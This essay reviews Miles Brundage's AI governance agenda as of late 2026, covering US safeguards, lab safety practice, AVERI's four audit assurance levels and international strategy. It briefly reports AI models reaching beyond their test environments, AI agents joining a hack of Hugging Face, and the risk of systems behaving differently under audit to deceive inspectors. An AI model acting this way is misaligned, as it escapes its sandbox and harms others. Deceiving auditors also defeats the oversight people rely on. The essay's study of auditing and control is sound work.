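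Federal AI safeguards are mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed an accord with four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

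A year after Brundage's deadline, the US has several state laws, a set of promises and some ambitious drafts. That is much more than it had in 2025, but it is not comprehensive regulation.

### Government capacity

In 2025 the government showed little interest in building this kind of expertise. Brundage had asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models, and the office that controls exports of advanced chips. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of regulation "under the guise of national security".

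The government changed course in 2026. In spring, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. A June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work and told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

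An episode in June suggests how far expertise lagged behind ambition. Days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a restricted consumer version, Fable 5, the administration ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models completely. The government later lifted the restrictions, but by mid-July had not officially explained either decision. Unnamed officials pointed to a way around Fable's safeguards, but Bailey writes that the same flaw existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025. He concludes that the US has no reliable way to measure the risk from frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution built to do either.

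More legal power would not solve this by itself. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined an OpenAI proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. She found that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control over AI or AI's ability to improve itself, and that the proposal never defines the "severe risk" it is meant to prevent. Developers could also release a model if CAISI failed to finish in time, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's staff and tools. The lack of an agreed standard makes Brundage's verdict hard to test, and it is a practical problem for governments too.

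Neither Bailey nor Khan counts engineers with security clearances, the measure Brundage suggested, but their findings make it hard to argue that the government has reached the level he wanted. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) was harsher, saying that society is unprepared for AI and "not showing signs of getting ready". The claim that there are no signs now looks too bleak for the US, where officials have at least started to prepare.

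### Safety practice at the labs

Brundage wrote in early 2026 that AI companies admitted to cutting some corners for fear of being left behind. He also thought much safety research was underfunded compared with work on making models more capable, and that it suffered because companies were reluctant to share information.

By September OpenAI had tightened its procedures for its Astra model. Lehane writes that the company monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. OpenAI also isolates its frontier research more strongly from other systems. The changes are substantial, but this account comes from OpenAI's own policy chief, in an essay about regulation.

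Outsiders have little evidence to check such accounts against. Brundage complained in early 2026 that companies had to disclose very little, and that none had to show how well a model's behaviour matched the written principles meant to guide it. He also doubted that all labs were equally careful. He thought it extremely unlikely that xAI had robust protections against misuse, given what had been reported about its safety culture.

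Brundage considers a company ready only if its safeguards keep up with its models. Lehane accepts much the same standard, writing that safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities and that technical work inside individual labs will not be enough. The incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments suggest that safeguards had fallen behind at three leading labs. The six companies in the September accord took until December to agree on a date for having even minimum internal standards for their safety controls.

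### Military AI

The evidence on military AI is thinner, and most of it concerns the US rather than talks between countries. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* mentions that Congress has passed a law to keep humans in the loop on nuclear weapons. In 2026 the administration tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use", while other officials worked to give agencies more access to Mythos. A government still arguing with its own supplier over military uses of AI is poorly placed to agree on rules with rivals, though diplomats may still have made progress. Brundage did not return to the subject in his early-2026 review.

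### Why companies would not fix this themselves

In his farewell essay, Brundage gave two reasons why companies may neglect safety even if their leaders care about it. One is that a company's interests differ from society's. A lab that skips a month of testing gets the whole benefit of launching earlier, but if the model causes harm, much of it falls on other people.

The other is that rivals cannot verify each other's restraint. Even if two labs would both prefer to slow down, neither can see how careful the other is being, and either might change its mind later, so each has reason to assume the worst and hurry. Brundage accepted that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, but he thought it irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are new, ambiguous, spread across many people, or unlikely but enormous.

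If this argument is right, a company that wants to be careful but fears being careful alone would ask for mandatory rules, as OpenAI has. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested a less generous explanation, that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. OpenAI says the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced labs, which would spare most start-ups. Khan points out that audits and tests would still impose costs on any start-up that reached the frontier.

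Staff behaviour is harder to explain this way. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees signed a statement asking the US to help them pace AI progress. They would have little need to ask a government for help if they could slow down safely on their own.

Companies do sometimes delay or restrict their models. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, though at the government's request. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos though no law required it, but when it planned to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Brundage's premise therefore holds in the modest form he gave it. Companies' incentives produce some caution, but less than governments, and sometimes the companies themselves, think necessary.

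Brundage complained about the rise in 2025 of political funding groups devoted to stopping AI regulation. OpenAI now supports some California bills that it did not endorse before, and Lehane says the company reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

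## Which questions did he consider unsolved, and where do they stand?

When he left OpenAI, Brundage thought that some AI policies, such as funding the US AI Safety Institute and the export-control office, lacked only political will. He thought other questions had no good answer yet, and that many of the proposals were bad or too vague to judge. He was most critical of ideas about international competition. He called racing a rival country as fast as possible a bad idea, and he found the proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together, vague.

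He planned to work on six connected topics: assessing and forecasting AI progress, regulating the safety and security of frontier AI, the economic effects of AI, speeding up beneficial uses of AI, compute governance, and "AI grand strategy", his name for humanity's overall plan for making AI benefit everyone. He has made the most progress on how a company can prove that it is safe. His grand strategy is still only outlined, and he has mostly left the economic questions to others.

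### Proving safety without exposing secrets

The evidence that would best convince outsiders of a lab's safety is often what the lab most needs to protect. Thieves want its model weights, and a detailed account of its safeguards would help people get around them. Brundage noted that arms control has the same difficulty, because countries must show they are keeping an agreement without revealing sensitive information.

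In June 2025 he broke the problem into three parts in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. Standards define what counts as "safe and secure enough", incentives give companies a reason to comply, and evidence shows outsiders that they do. For incentives, he preferred a federal law that would fine violators while encouraging companies to report honest mistakes, but he thought insurers, investors and government buyers could also apply pressure. Evidence can come from what a company publishes, from outsiders who inspect what it cannot publish, and from whistleblowers. Protecting whistleblowers helps even when nobody complains, because if employees can safely report violations and don't, outsiders have some reason to believe there are no flagrant ones.

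A month earlier, in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage had argued that outsiders should judge whole companies as well as single models. Testing only a product misses some risks. For example, a lab may use its most capable model internally and never sell it, or let staff use work accounts on personal phones, which makes its secrets easier to steal. Companies also change their policies less often than their models, so an inspector with limited time can do a more thorough job.

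His strongest reason was what he called "the Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen built cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, so accurate tests led to wrong conclusions. If a lab has a strong motive to deceive, an inspector has to find out whether the model being tested is the one people actually use, and no test of that model can show this. Brundage still wanted outsiders to examine individual systems, because he doubted that anyone could tell whether a company follows its policies without sometimes checking the details.

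### AVERI and its four levels of assurance

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It studies auditing methods, builds tools, helps write standards and promotes policies that would increase demand for audits. It plans some pilot audits with companies but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

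AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, and several current and former employees of frontier labs. No donor provides most of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models, which is awkward for an organisation that Brundage wanted to be independent of the industry. The AI Underwriting Company, another donor, may have a commercial interest, since AVERI argues that audits would give insurers the data they need to cover AI risks.

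*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information. The risks to examine are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

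The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because a three-week test and a permanent inspection justify very different degrees of trust. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | What auditors get | What they can find | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks or a few months with several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring failures in safeguards | Anything the company conceals, since auditors largely take its word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
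| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with partial access to the workings of key systems, records of computing use, and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
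| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous access for several independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level solves the Volkswagen problem, because even at AAL-2 the auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 would catch most deception but would not satisfy a very sceptical rival when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for that case, but in January 2026 the researchers considered it infeasible and thought it might be ready by late 2027 if major investment began soon.

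### Access, independence and quality

Ordinary methods can solve part of the access problem. Auditors can work on the company's premises or use laptops that it issues and monitors, much as a buyer's advisers inspect confidential files before a merger. It is harder to run a test that prevents the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

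Independence is harder because few people have the skills, and many of them own shares in frontier labs. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and let others take part if they disclose theirs. They also worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, which has caused repeated problems in other industries. An auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient even if the fee does not depend on the result. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

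AI auditing has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough to audit against. AVERI staff helped write a first standard, AEF-1, which covers issues such as access and conflicts of interest, and which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". He wants a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US nonprofit created after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors. The AI version would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would also have to revise its standards often, because companies learn to satisfy a fixed checklist without becoming safer.

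### Auditing by late 2026

Auditing has spread faster than the standards for it. Illinois now requires audits. The six companies in the September accord have agreed to hire auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due, so the auditors may have little to check at first. Companies that hire their own auditors also recreate the conflict of interest that Brundage and his colleagues hoped to avoid.

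An investigation at OpenAI shows what deep access involves in practice. After a group of AI agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let the evaluation group METR examine the evidence. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. METR could not read all this in time, so it used AI for the analysis and spent roughly $400,000 on API credits. It was left unsure whether the AI it used had described the agents truthfully.

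That sum, for analyzing one incident, is within the range AVERI's paper gives for an entire AAL-1 audit. The comparison is rough, since METR was investigating a hack and not auditing a product, but it suggests that the estimates for deeper audits may be too low. Auditors who depend on AI also have to check whether they can trust it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko raises the related concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

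Other critics doubt that finding problems will be enough. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, says outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change how companies behave (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Brundage's own framework supports this criticism, since evidence has little effect on a company with no incentive to act on it.

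His case for judging whole companies has done better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses labs as organisations, praises OpenAI's external testing. It also recommends that the company stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group and evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use models widely, and testing a single released model would not have revealed either weakness.

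### Should one project build advanced AI, or many?

The central trade-off in Brundage's grand strategy concerns how many groups should build advanced AI. Having many developers keeps any single company or government from gaining too much power. But it also spreads the best safety and security experts across projects, so each expert helps only one, and competition leaves every project less time to be careful.

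*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes a model that supports the worry about safety. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms puts more of the total into speed and makes catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. This is a reason to have fewer projects, but the model doesn't address who would control the remaining ones, which worried Brundage just as much.

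After leaving OpenAI, he tried to make the "CERN for AI" less vague. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposed that a growing coalition of companies and countries should:

1. design and build highly secure chips and data centres;
2. pool their safety research and agree on how to make AI more capable safely;
3. develop AI well beyond human intelligence while keeping it aligned with human values;
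4. distribute the resulting AI, or weaker versions of it, around the world.

The order reflects Brundage's view that security has to come first. He wanted to keep the technology in one project but share control of it more widely, to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. The public could help set limits on risk, more groups would have to approve the most important decisions, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of those decisions.

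In his farewell essay, Brundage had suggested another way to combine the two, a multilateral veto over large uses of computing power. Experts could work together on a few large projects, but no country could train or run the biggest systems against the others' wishes. He admitted it might be hard to carry out. A veto can't stop computing that nobody detects, so it would need something close to the AAL-4 inspections, which do not yet exist. Brundage also warned that a member of his joint project might vote to slow it down while a secret project of its own caught up.

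He left other large gaps. He was unsure what to do about military AI, did not work out who could sell the results, and acknowledged that the US and China have very little trust in each other. Some critics reject the whole approach. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* instead favours an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In June 2025 Brundage pointed to the situation in Iran as a sign that an "IAEA for AI" would not be enough to prevent international crises.

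### Why he thinks no one can monopolise advanced AI

Brundage expects any plan to need China's cooperation. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, he wrote *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*. He argued that the US had no secret ingredient to protect, because superhuman AI needs only scale (computing power and data) and skill (dozens to hundreds of talented researchers and engineers). At OpenAI he had watched other companies match each advance, typically within months and for much less money.

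He supported export controls on chips to keep an advantage, not to stop China. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) add that computing power brings diminishing returns, so ten times as much gives far less than ten times the performance. They also argue against the hope, which they attribute to Dario Amodei, that the US alone could have very advanced AI.

The argument is strong against a permanent monopoly but weaker against a temporary, decisive lead. Brundage acknowledged that automated AI researchers might set off an "intelligence explosion" and give the US dramatically better models. He argued that China would still have great military and economic power in second place, but this is true only if the leader does not use its advantage to stop China from catching up. Two companies separately made the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, which fits his view,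 but both are American.

His view also creates a problem for his joint project, which was supposed to get far enough ahead to take its time on safety. If rivals can copy advances within months, that lead will not last. The project might keep it if most of the leading companies and countries joined, or if it controlled enough of the world's chips. Brundage also considered dividing technical secrets among its staff, but worried that too much secrecy would make outsiders trust the project less.

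Brundage and Werner wanted the US and China to compete while agreeing on limits that each could verify, probably by tracking computing power. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe see a serious obstacle to this. Military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and enforce standards that make military AI easier to recognise. The collection's editors think this could put Brundage's call for standards, verification and incentives into practice.

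### How fast should AI advance?

Brundage wanted the debate about the pace of AI development to consider more options than accelerating as much as possible or pausing, but he did not name a speed himself. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps replies that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, but competitors have good reasons to keep secrets, so Brundage has the better case unless someone solves the problem of verification.

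Some leading labs now accept slowing down in principle. When an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, he answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow development when needed. Neither position settles how fast AI should advance or who should decide.

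Brundage also asked whether economists could calculate a "social cost of silicon". Climate economists estimate the social cost of carbon, the total damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, which governments can weigh against the benefits of a policy. A similar figure for computing power would help them judge whether faster AI progress was worth the risk. He offered no method or estimate. The comparison has a weakness, because the same chip can help design a medicine or a weapon, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whoever emits it. An average across uses would also depend heavily on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure.

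### Who should share in the gains?

Brundage expects AI to cause hardship before it brings abundance. In *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)* (February 2025), he was "quite confident" that AI would eliminate many millions of jobs in the next few years, and was especially concerned about call-centre workers in developing countries. In the RAND collection, he forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer. That date has not passed, and AI's ability to do a job does not show how soon employers will use AI for it.

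He thinks humanity should eventually end the obligation to work for a living, and considers this one of the best reasons to build AGI. With enough growth and fair distribution, everyone could retire early and live well. He feared that a careless transition would lead to stagnation, as in the film *WALL-E*, where people have machines do everything for them. He called for forecasts of which jobs would disappear first and for more debate about paid work, education and leisure, but did not propose a system to replace wages.

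Brundage mostly had questions about taxation and did not say which policy he preferred. A government could tax robots, computing power or the value that AI adds, or it could change its other taxes instead. The choice matters most if income moves from workers to the owners of capital, because a state that relies on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed support. A tax on computing power might be fairly easy to collect, since officials can count chips, but it would also make beneficial uses more expensive.

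He chose not to concentrate on these economic questions in 2025. AVERI's plan for audits also leaves economic transformation off its list of risks, though Brundage and his colleagues do not oppose auditing it. A lab could therefore pass every audit in the plan even if its products put millions of people out of work.

Unequal access to AI is a more immediate concern. For a short time, free and paying users could both use OpenAI's best model, GPT-4o, and differed only in how much they could use it. Brundage expected the gap to grow because newer models give better answers when given more computing power, and companies charge for that. He did not object to every difference, but he feared a world of "cognitive haves and have-nots" and asked how much inequality would be acceptable.

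Since then, safety restrictions on models such as Mythos and Astra have widened the gap in a way that money alone cannot fix. Brundage's joint project would have given people everywhere some access to its best AI, perhaps with limits on use, and freer access to weaker versions. He did not explain who would set those limits or how people could challenge them.
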